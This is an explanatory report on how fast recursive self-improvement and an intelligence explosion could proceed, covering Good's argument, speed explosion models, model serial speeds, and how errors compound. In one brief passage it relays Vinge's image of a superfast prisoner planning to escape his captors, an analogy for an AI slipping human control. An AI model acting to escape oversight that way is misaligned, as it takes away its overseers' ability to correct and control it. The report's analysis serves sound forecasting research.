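# How fast a machine intelligence could improve itself: what would speed it up and what would hold it back

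## What does it mean for a machine to improve itself, and how is its speed measured?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. A program contributes to this loop when it writes part of its successor's code or finds a cheaper way to train it. If the successor is better at this work, it can contribute more to the system after it. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time as pure speculation. Parts of it are now routine in AI laboratories, where models write code and run experiments to help develop their successors. People disagree about how fast the loop could run, partly because they use "improve" and "fast" in different senses.

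### Good's argument and its hidden step

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of the idea in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). Good (1962) had already described a similar process in *The Scientist Speculates*. People would build a machine with the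 latent intelligence of a small lizard, then pay a good deal more for one with that of a baby, and slightly more again for one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's premises establish only one step, from one machine to a better one, and an explosion needs many. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left the repetition implicit: the first AI makes a second, the second makes a third, and so on. But even endless repetition does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first successor is better by one unit, the second by half a unit more, and the third by a quarter. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches two units. Or suppose every successor adds a full unit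 but takes twice as long to build as the one before. The total gain then has no limit, but the tenth successor takes 512 times as long to build as the first.

So Good needs a further premise, that a machine able to design better machines will do so ever faster. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a related claim, the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This is slightly weaker than the premise Good needs. If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage and takes the same time to build, the result is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest at a fixed rate. For the growth rate to rise, the percentage gains must get larger or the generations must get shorter.

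*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with Good on this point. In its economic models, an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that cleverer machines cannot supply themselves, such as compute (the amount of calculation available to or spent on a task). Whether either happens is an empirical question, which Good's argument cannot settle because it works from definitions.

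### One term, several meanings

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of advanced AI systems, reviewed current uses of "recursive self-improvement" in a short research note. It found that everyone uses the term for a feedback loop in which what models can do affects how models get better. For some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback counts, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic apply it only to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they wrote in June 2026 that nobody had reached that point. Clark has also used the term more broadly. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous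 successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound.

Cunningham and colleagues respond by dropping the term from their technical vocabulary and defining four others.

| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues | What can still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Outputs of a system today return as its inputs tomorrow | The effect may be tiny; most technologies qualify |
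| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Humans may go on doing the work, because of regulation or slow adoption |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to accelerate progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute | The acceleration may stop after a while |
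| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | (nothing weaker qualifies) |

People most often confuse the second and third rows. A laboratory could replace every researcher with software and then see progress slow down because the easy discoveries were gone. Progress could also accelerate while humans still did a good part of the work, if the feedback was strong enough.

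The fourth row sets a much stricter standard than anything Good had in mind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets no numerical threshold and calls it an explosion whenever the loop makes AI progress very fast. Ord, who studies the mathematics of growth to infinity, is not sure anyone in the field expects such growth to happen, because the equations would stop matching reality before then.

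From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in Ord's broad sense. The term covers laboratories where humans do almost everything and those where they do nothing, systems that edit their own files and systems that build a new one from scratch, and loops whose gains soon fade. "Intelligence explosion" has Good's looser meaning of very rapid growth in machine intelligence, produced by machines designing better machines. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means the narrower condition in the table, progress that keeps speeding up with no additional researchers or compute.

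Whether a system has improved always depends on the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all of them study one modest kind of improvement, in which a system gets better against a fixed, external test, such as a proof checker or a test suite for code. A system that also rewrites its own evaluator is far less predictable. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* goes further and claims that no change is strictly an improvement, since every gain in one area brings a loss in another. That is too strong, because a program that returns the same answers in half the time with the same memory has lost nothing. But he has a point about general-purpose systems. If one version plays better chess and the other better poker, somebody has to decide how much each game counts before calling either version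 an improvement.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine intellect could exceed a human one. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group commentary on Bostrom's chapter, compares the three to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

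The speed and number of digital researchers are easy to confuse, because more compute can increase either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the choice as one between depth, where a single line of reasoning runs faster, and breadth, where more lines of reasoning run in parallel. The difference matters when the work can't be divided. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to spend effort on communication. It may have more varied knowledge, but a single fast mind could try the same variety of approaches one after another, so *Superintelligence 5* concludes that speed can do anything numbers can do, at least as well.

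Forecasts often combine the number of AI systems with the speed at which each one thinks. In one definition that Cunningham collects, from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden in 2025, AI has automated research when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This multiplies the hours of labour by 900, but a chain of steps in which each depends on the last gets only 30 times shorter. In 1965, Good expected computer components to pulse about a million times faster than the brain's, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

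Quality is the hardest of the three to measure, since nobody knows what it would mean to multiply it by ten. It is also hard to separate from speed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) imagines two programs that give identical outputs for identical inputs, one of them faster, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. It argues that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence. But an agent that can calculate more before each decision will decide better if its algorithm uses the extra calculation well, as a chess program can when it has more time for each move. More broadly, Bostrom allows that any of the three forms could eventually develop the other two, though they suit different tasks at the start.

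### Software, hardware and algorithmic efficiency

An AI system can help its successor by improving the software or the hardware. Davidson and colleagues split the hardware side in two, which gives three feedback loops. In the first, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a trained model. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, robots build more chip factories and therefore more chips. The loops differ in generation time, the time one cycle takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into production and making enough chips to be useful takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, partly because its cycle is the shortest and partly because the work takes place entirely on computers.

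Better hardware provides more compute. AI companies use it for training models, test runs in research (experimental compute) and running the finished models (inference compute). A company that uses AI systems as researchers needs inference compute to run them. Better software gets more out of the same compute. This is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. When the same result takes half the compute, efficiency has doubled. In their example, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released that language model, and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. The figure describes one narrow target, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a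 fuller account would consider what models can do with their training and how the gain varies with scale.

Efficiency is also different from intelligence. Ord explains that in many recent models of the loop, the total amount of AI research labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. Doubling the efficiency on a fixed stock of chips lets twice as many digital researchers work at once, but makes none of them more intelligent. Ord calls runaway growth in such a model an "efficiency explosion" or, more exactly, a "labour explosion". In Bostrom's terms, it is growth in numbers. Ord treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, because the same researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But a lower bound on labour is not an estimate of how intelligence would grow.

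### The Elo rating, and why the scale matters

Chess has a widely accepted scale of ability, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It turns the gap between two players' ratings into a prediction:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is a player's lead in rating points and $E$ is the expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. Equally rated players have $d = 0$ and an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, so $E$ is 1/1.56, or about 0.64.

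Rearranging the formula shows that the odds, $E/(1-E)$, equal $10^{d/400}$. Adding the same number of points to a lead therefore always multiplies the odds by the same factor, and 400 points multiply them by ten. Ord traces this to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with constants chosen to fit an older chess ranking.

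Suppose a program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 200 points every five years.

| Years | Elo lead | Odds against the fixed opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 15 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

For the same games, progress is perfectly steady in Elo points and exponential in odds, while expected score has almost stopped rising after ten years. Ord raises this point in August 2026 against papers that contrast chess, where AI supposedly improves "only" linearly, with fields where it improves exponentially. Progress in chess has been roughly linear in Elo, which makes it roughly exponential in the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. He doubts that the question of which measure is natural always has a correct answer.

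The choice of scale also affects whether growth counts as self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on whether the percentage growth rate is rising. A quantity that grows by 50% a year has a constant growth rate, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so the logarithm's percentage growth rate falls. One laboratory's record could therefore count as accelerating on one scale and slowing on another. Cunningham and colleagues apply their condition first to algorithmic efficiency, and they allow that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not.

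Growth to infinity by a finite date depends less on the choice of scale, because Ord shows that if a quantity grows this way, so does its logarithm. But other changes of scale can remove the infinity. For example, a machine's average time between mistakes goes to infinity as its reliability reaches 100%, which is a finite value. METR's widely used time horizon behaves somewhat like this. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR tests, but the system might still be poor at learning on the job or at anything else the tasks leave out.

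The date of a milestone does not depend on the scale used to measure ability. A program first beats the world champion on the same day whether its skill is measured in Elo points, odds or percentages, and the number of months between two named systems is also the same on any scale. Davidson and colleagues use this when they say that progress accelerates if each increment, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. But judging whether the increments are equal in size still requires a scale. "Fast" has a definite meaning only when the speaker says whether it refers to Elo points per year, doublings of efficiency per year, or months to a stated milestone.

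## How much faster than a human could a machine think, and what would speed alone buy?

The simplest advantage a digital researcher could have over a human one is doing the same thinking in less time. Two indirect measures of thinking speed give very different estimates of this advantage. Comparisons of brain and computer parts suggest a factor of millions, while the rate at which current models write suggests a factor of ten to a few hundred.

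### Neurons and chips

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, makes the usual comparison between the speeds of brains and computer hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. Bostrom infers that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain gets so much done in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once. Many important algorithms can't be divided up this way, and a machine built for fast sequential work would have a large advantage on those.

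A chip that cycles ten million times faster than a neuron fires does not think ten million times faster, because each cycle does far less than one firing. The late-1980s essay *After Life* estimated the difference for the retina, whose job engineers had already tried to program. Reproducing a single output from one of the retina's ganglion cells, which report lines, spots and movement, takes at least 100 computer instructions. The retina delivers a million such outputs ten times a second, so it does the work of a billion instructions a second. The essay multiplies this by 10,000 for the whole brain, which gives ten trillion instructions a second. A single processor that executes one instruction per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would be 5,000 times slower than that, needing well over an hour to do one second of the brain's work. The chips that run AI models close the gap as the brain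 does, by doing many operations at once.

Physics leaves room for faster parts. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, estimates that current computers run about 100,000 times slower than the rate at which switching would start to break chemical bonds. But signals already travel at close to the speed of light, about a foot per nanosecond, so a machine that thinks much faster must also be smaller. Bostrom also compares sizes. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange signals within ten milliseconds, a brain can fill only about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet. But Bostrom's chip completes twenty million cycles in ten milliseconds, so a machine that large could think as a single unit only at roughly the pace of a brain.

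### How fast current models write

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average roughly three quarters of a word in English. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an "Ultrafast" service for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised chips made by Cerebras. The service generates up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard rate, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026). This implies about 54 a second for the ordinary service. *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 a second for the August version of DeepSeek's largest model. In February, a lightweight coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, exceeded 1,000 a second on Cerebras chips, as AI Central's *Cerebras* reports.

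For comparison, people speak English at very roughly 150 words a minute, type at 40 and read silently at 240.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech | Multiple of typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 2,400 | 16 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 23 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 | 840 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 45,000 | over 300 | over 1,100 |

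An ordinary model writes about ten times faster than a person reads, and the Ultrafast service about 140 times faster. The fastest figures are maximums reported by the companies that sell the service. Writing for Cerebras, Er (2026) claims in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that the service runs at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with no loss of quality. Published speeds can also leave out the wait before the first words arrive. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, measures speed only after the first piece of the answer has arrived.

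Even at 750 tokens a second, a chip with a two-gigahertz clock runs through about 2.7 million cycles for each token. It spends much of that time waiting for memory. A model can't start the next token until it has finished the current one, and for every token the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion of them per token. A model also has to work through its layers in order, since each layer takes the previous one's output as its input. According to AI Central, Cerebras makes one enormous chip to fit a kind of memory that is about 1,000 times faster at single lookups than the memory on standard AI chips. That memory takes up far more space and costs far more to make. A better chip can therefore raise serial speed, the speed of one chain of dependent steps, but the gain so far is about tenfold, far short of a millionfold.

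Writing speed is also a poor measure of thinking speed. Current models reason by writing, and may produce thousands of tokens on a point that a person sees at a glance, while a person may spend an hour on a paragraph that takes three minutes to type. It would be fairer to compare how long each takes to finish the same work. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* now ranks models by time per task, and the quickest are GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra at their "low" settings. It ranks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at their "max" settings as the most intelligent. At present, then, a user who wants the best answer usually has to wait longer for it.

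OpenAI has suggested that, with faster models, research teams that normally run experiments overnight and read the results in the morning could complete several rounds in a working day. If that is right, a fourteenfold increase in writing speed would add a handful of rounds per day. OpenAI gives no measurements to support this.

### One fast researcher or several ordinary ones

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between running one copy of a model quickly and running many copies more slowly. Prices give a rough idea of the tradeoff. In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that, for very long inputs, it would cost $60 per million tokens read and $225 per million written, compared with $10 and $37.50 for the ordinary version. Because each token cost six times as much, a customer who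 chose the fast version got one-sixth as much total output for the same money.

The price difference between faster and slower service may not match the difference in cost, but it has an engineering reason. Once a chip has fetched a model's parameters from memory, it can use them for many users' tokens at the same time. If it serves fewer users at once, each gets answers sooner, but the chip produces fewer tokens in total.

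Whether the fast copy is worth the money depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Sandberg contrasts adding up 1,024 numbers with calculating the path of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. One processor needs 1,023 additions, one after another, to get the sum, but 512 processors can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Extra processors don't help with the three bodies, because each position depends on the one before. The longest chain of dependent steps in a task, its critical path, sets a minimum time that no number of processors can reduce.

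Research includes both work that can be done in parallel and work that must be done in sequence. A team can test fifty settings of a training program at once, but it has to run ten experiments one after another if the design of each depends on the last result. Suppose a project consists of ten such steps, each needing a week of thought. In ten weeks, six ordinary copies can finish six separate projects, while a single copy running 2.5 times as fast finishes two and a half. But the fast copy has its first result after four weeks. If the second project builds on the first, the six copies can't start it until week ten, when the fast copy has already finished it and is halfway through the third.

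Running more copies of a machine can partly make up for slower thinking, because the copies can prepare for results that haven't arrived. If each experiment has three possible outcomes, three copies can design the three possible follow-ups in advance. But covering every possibility for the third experiment takes nine designs, and for the tenth it takes 19,683. Making up for speed this way therefore takes a very large number of copies when the chain of reasoning is long.

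Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. He also suggests that extra parallel power could do more than add workers, because it might act like a larger working memory inside a single mind, letting it weigh more considerations in one decision. Ordinary organisations don't get this benefit, and *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields tend to move more slowly than the people in them.

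### The explosion that takes four years

Faster computers could let digital researchers design still faster computers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a "speed explosion", to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The best-known version comes from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of a researcher's working time, and that machines have just reached human level. They need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the two years after that into six months. The total is

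$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years.}$$

The sum never exceeds four, however many terms are added, so speed would pass every finite limit before the end of the fourth year without any machine becoming more intelligent. Chalmers stresses that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though he thinks they would work well together. If each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence too would pass every finite level within the four years.

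Solomonoff's own model is different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined people buying more and more machine researchers, each about as capable as a human one. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and set it to 1 at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let $s$ be the rate of spending on machines. Then

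$$\frac{dc}{dt} = s\,x, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = 0.173\,c.$$

In the first equation, the community grows with the amount spent and with what each dollar buys. In the second, a larger community improves computers faster. Solomonoff chose the constant 0.173 so that a community of the original size would double $x$ every four years, which was his estimate of the trend at the time. With $s = 1$, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and $c$ reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Spending a hundred times less makes it take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

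The number of researchers grows in this model, but none of them has to think faster. The model assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, which is doubtful when their steps depend on one another. In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that he expected even more from a single machine. With $n$ times the capacity, it would do much more than $n$ times the work, because its parts could share everything in detail, while human scientists have to put their ideas into words. It was better, he wrote, "to have two experts in the same head than two in the same room." He gave no evidence for this, and his argument applies to one large mind rather than to many copies of a small one.

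The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of the steady doubling the argument needs. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, then admitted that this was "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. Under the weaker assumption that computing power grows as the square of knowledge, the model still reaches infinity on a definite date. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, the result is ordinary exponential growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, covered the cases in between. A quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to any power above 1 becomes infinite in finite time. If the power is $1 + 1/n$, this happens at time $n$, so an exponent of 1.1 gives infinity at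 time 10 and 1.01 gives it at time 100.

Ord restates the result in terms of successive generations of machines. Suppose the $n$th generation runs $n^2$ times as fast as the first, so that each generation improves on the last by a smaller percentage. The building times are then 2 years, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the $n$th generation is only $n$ times as fast, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A hundred generations would take about ten years. The exact boundary lies slightly above the second case. The argument therefore needs the building times to keep shrinking quickly enough forever, but it doesn't need speed to double every time.

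In practice two of its assumptions fail. The first is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Ord notes that Moore's law, the long trend of exponential improvement in computing, has needed ever more labour and capital to continue. If each doubling took one and a half times the work of the last, the four years would become eight. If each took twice the work, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the added work, so every doubling would take two years and there would be no explosion.

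The second is that nothing in the cycle takes a fixed time. In the original sum, the twentieth doubling takes two minutes, including the time to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. If every cycle also needs six months of factory time, the first doubling takes two and a half years and the second one and a half, so after four years the machines are four times as fast instead of infinitely fast. The pace then approaches one doubling every six months. Speed still grows about four-thousandfold in the first ten years, but the growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

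Better chips do not necessarily make a machine think faster. Sotala noted in 2012 that recent gains in computing power had come increasingly from doing more things at once. Such chips would give a laboratory more digital researchers, or larger ones, without making any of them think faster. The Cerebras figures suggest that designers can still increase serial speed when customers will pay for it. But those figures reflect a single jump to a new kind of hardware, so we can infer little from them about whether each generation of chips could bring a similar gain.

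### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that speed was the right thing to focus on. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only this. He contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which he thought differed in kind but found hard to describe. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

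Vinge thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. In the same passage he imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. Unlike the dog, the prisoner starts with a human mind, and he has about 2,700 years to plan his escape for each day that passes outside. Vinge had little doubt that he would succeed.

The usual reply to Vinge is that speed can improve the quality of thought, because a fast mind can try more possibilities and keep the best, as a chess program does when it has more time for each move. Vinge himself gives a similar explanation for why people solve problems better than animals. Natural selection has to test each solution in the world, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations much faster to bring about another change as large.

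A little arithmetic shows when this reply works. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A researcher whose chance of success on each attempt, $p$, is one in a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and more than 99% in five thousand. For that researcher, speed produces something that looks like greater ability. If $p$ is zero, as it presumably is for a dog faced with calculus, no number of attempts will help. If $p$ is one in a trillion and an ordinary lifetime holds one attempt, a mind running a million times faster would still need a million lifetimes, on average, to succeed. The attempts must also differ from one another, because repeating the same mistake doesn't add another chance of success.

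Making many attempts helps a mind only if it can tell which ones succeeded. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human expertise and finds that practice alone doesn't produce it. People improve when they get quick, clear feedback, as chess masters, weather forecasters and test pilots do. Sotala's review lists stock brokers and clinical psychologists among the professions with poor performance, and in some such fields experienced people do little better than beginners. A mind that practised for a thousand years without feedback could keep repeating its errors with more confidence. Sandberg adds that faster decisions aren't necessarily better, since they may rest on very little data.

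Vinge allowed that if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast, "we might see something different". Recursive self-improvement consists of such rewiring, so his objection applies with full force only to a system that can't do any of it. A model that sometimes finds a real improvement to its own training program can already do some, and more speed will let it find more improvements. How many more depends on how soon it can tell good ideas from bad ones. A proof checker may check a proof in seconds, but a prediction about which line of research will matter in two years takes two years to test, however fast the researcher thinks.

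## What do consistency, exact memory and precision add?

Even at human speed, a digital researcher might outperform a human one by making fewer mistakes, forgetting nothing it has read and calculating exactly. In a long piece of work, one error can spoil everything that follows, so a small difference in the error rate can matter more than a large difference in speed. Ordinary computer programs have had all three advantages for decades, but today's AI models have them only in part, even though they run on the same kind of machine.

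### What the inventories list

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, listed the advantages that ordinary programs already had over people. They do repetitive work without boredom, and they complete long, complicated tasks without the errors people make when distracted or when they have too much to keep in mind. Their hardware copies data without loss and calculates very precisely. Yudkowsky warned that a real AI might not inherit any of these advantages, because its thinking would take place many layers above the exact arithmetic, much as a person's thinking takes place many layers above the single cell.

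His example of the benefit of consistency is the optimising compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into fast machine instructions. An expert can sometimes still beat it on a short stretch of code where speed is critical. But the compiler optimises every line of a large program equally thoroughly, and people no longer do most of this work by hand. The example also shows the limit of consistency, because a compiler speeds up a program without redesigning it and can't speed it up further once it has applied all its optimisations.

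Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists similar advantages in its third chapter, including storage, reliability and lifespan for hardware, and ease of editing, copying and sharing memories for software. A person can hold only four or five items in working memory, tires after a few hours and begins to decline after a few decades. A researcher without these limits could compare a new result with every earlier experiment in the laboratory, including failed ones that nobody wrote up properly, and would be less likely to repeat those failures.

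Copying a digital mind saves training time. Sotala points out that a human needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, while a copy needs only hardware to run on. If skills can be separated from the rest of the mind, one copy could learn a skill and pass it to all the others. Copies would also misunderstand one another less often than people do, because they start with the same concepts.

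Self-inspection matters most directly for recursive self-improvement. People can think about their own thoughts, but they can't watch themselves form a memory or edit the process. A digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, change something different in each, test them at length and delete the ones that got worse. Because the copies start out identical, any difference between them must come from the change or from chance, which no experiment on human researchers can guarantee. Ruling out chance can still take many trials. If one version succeeds at 50% of its tasks and another at 51%, each needs about 20,000 trials for the difference to be twice its standard error.

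Sotala concludes that most of these advantages depend on how easily people or the system itself can understand and modify a digital mind. He allows that intelligence may be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory, in which case improving it would be slow. Today's models fit this pessimistic case fairly well. Anyone with the parameters can copy them exactly in minutes, but nobody can tell which of the billions of numbers to change just by inspecting them.

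### How errors compound

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $q$ independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing it is $q^n$, and the longest chain that succeeds at least half the time has

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q} \text{ steps.}$$

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Chain completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
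| 90% | 0.003% | almost never | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the average run of steps without an error ten times longer. A researcher with 99% reliability needs about 23,000 attempts on average to complete 1,000 steps without an error, while one with 99.9% needs fewer than three. If errors come to light only at the end of an attempt, the less reliable researcher would have to work about 8,500 times faster to keep up.

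This arithmetic underlies the O-ring theory of production, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, each worker has some probability of doing a task properly, and the value of the product depends on all these probabilities multiplied together. An employer therefore can't replace one excellent worker with two mediocre ones. The model also implies that making one task more reliable adds more value when the others are already reliable. If nine stages of a ten-stage research project each succeed 90% of the time, making the tenth perfect instead of 90% reliable raises the project's chance of success from 35% to 39%. If the other nine each succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement raises it from 82% to 91%.

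But real projects aren't usually this fragile, because people notice mistakes and go back. Suppose the researcher with 99% reliability can check the work after every hundred steps and redo a block that has gone wrong. Each block then takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole 1,000-step task takes about 2,700 steps. Without the checks, it would take around 23 million. A good way to detect errors can therefore help as much as a much lower error rate, and it is often easier to build.

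Machines can also vote. Let several copies answer each step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of its rival. If each vote is right with probability $q$, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{k}}.$$

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct ($q$ = 99%) and the winning answer must lead by four votes, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a hundred million. A chain of a million steps would then have a 99% chance of containing no errors, for only about four times the work of taking one vote per step.

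Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this kind of voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a language model, had the calls vote, and discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as the wrong format. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because it splits into tiny steps and each step has one right answer that depends only on the current position. The formula also assumes that the votes are independent, so voting won't correct a mistake that the model makes the same way every time.

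Exact calculation usually helps less than reliability, partly because it can't correct errors in the data. Sotala's later paper notes that small errors in the starting data grow as a forecast reaches further ahead, so for many kinds of prediction the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. If the error doubles every day, measuring ten times more precisely extends a weather forecast by only a little over three days, whatever its original length. By contrast, a system that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete a chain of steps ten times as long with the same chance of success.

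### When only the best result counts

In much of research, a failed attempt does little harm, whereas the calculations so far assume that it does a lot. A laboratory can try a thousand changes to its training program, discard 999 and keep the one that works. Its progress then depends on its best result, so a consistent worker of average ability may add very little.

Some randomness helps in work where the best result matters most. Suppose one researcher always finds an improvement worth 10 units, while another's finds follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. After four attempts, the second researcher's best find is expected to be worth slightly more than 10. The expected value rises to about 13 after ten attempts and about 21 after a thousand, while the first researcher's best find is still worth 10.

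Two systems can have the same average score but suit different work. One might solve every problem of ordinary difficulty, while the other sometimes solves much harder problems but fails at some easy ones. A laboratory would want the consistent system to maintain its computer cluster and the other to look for a new training method.

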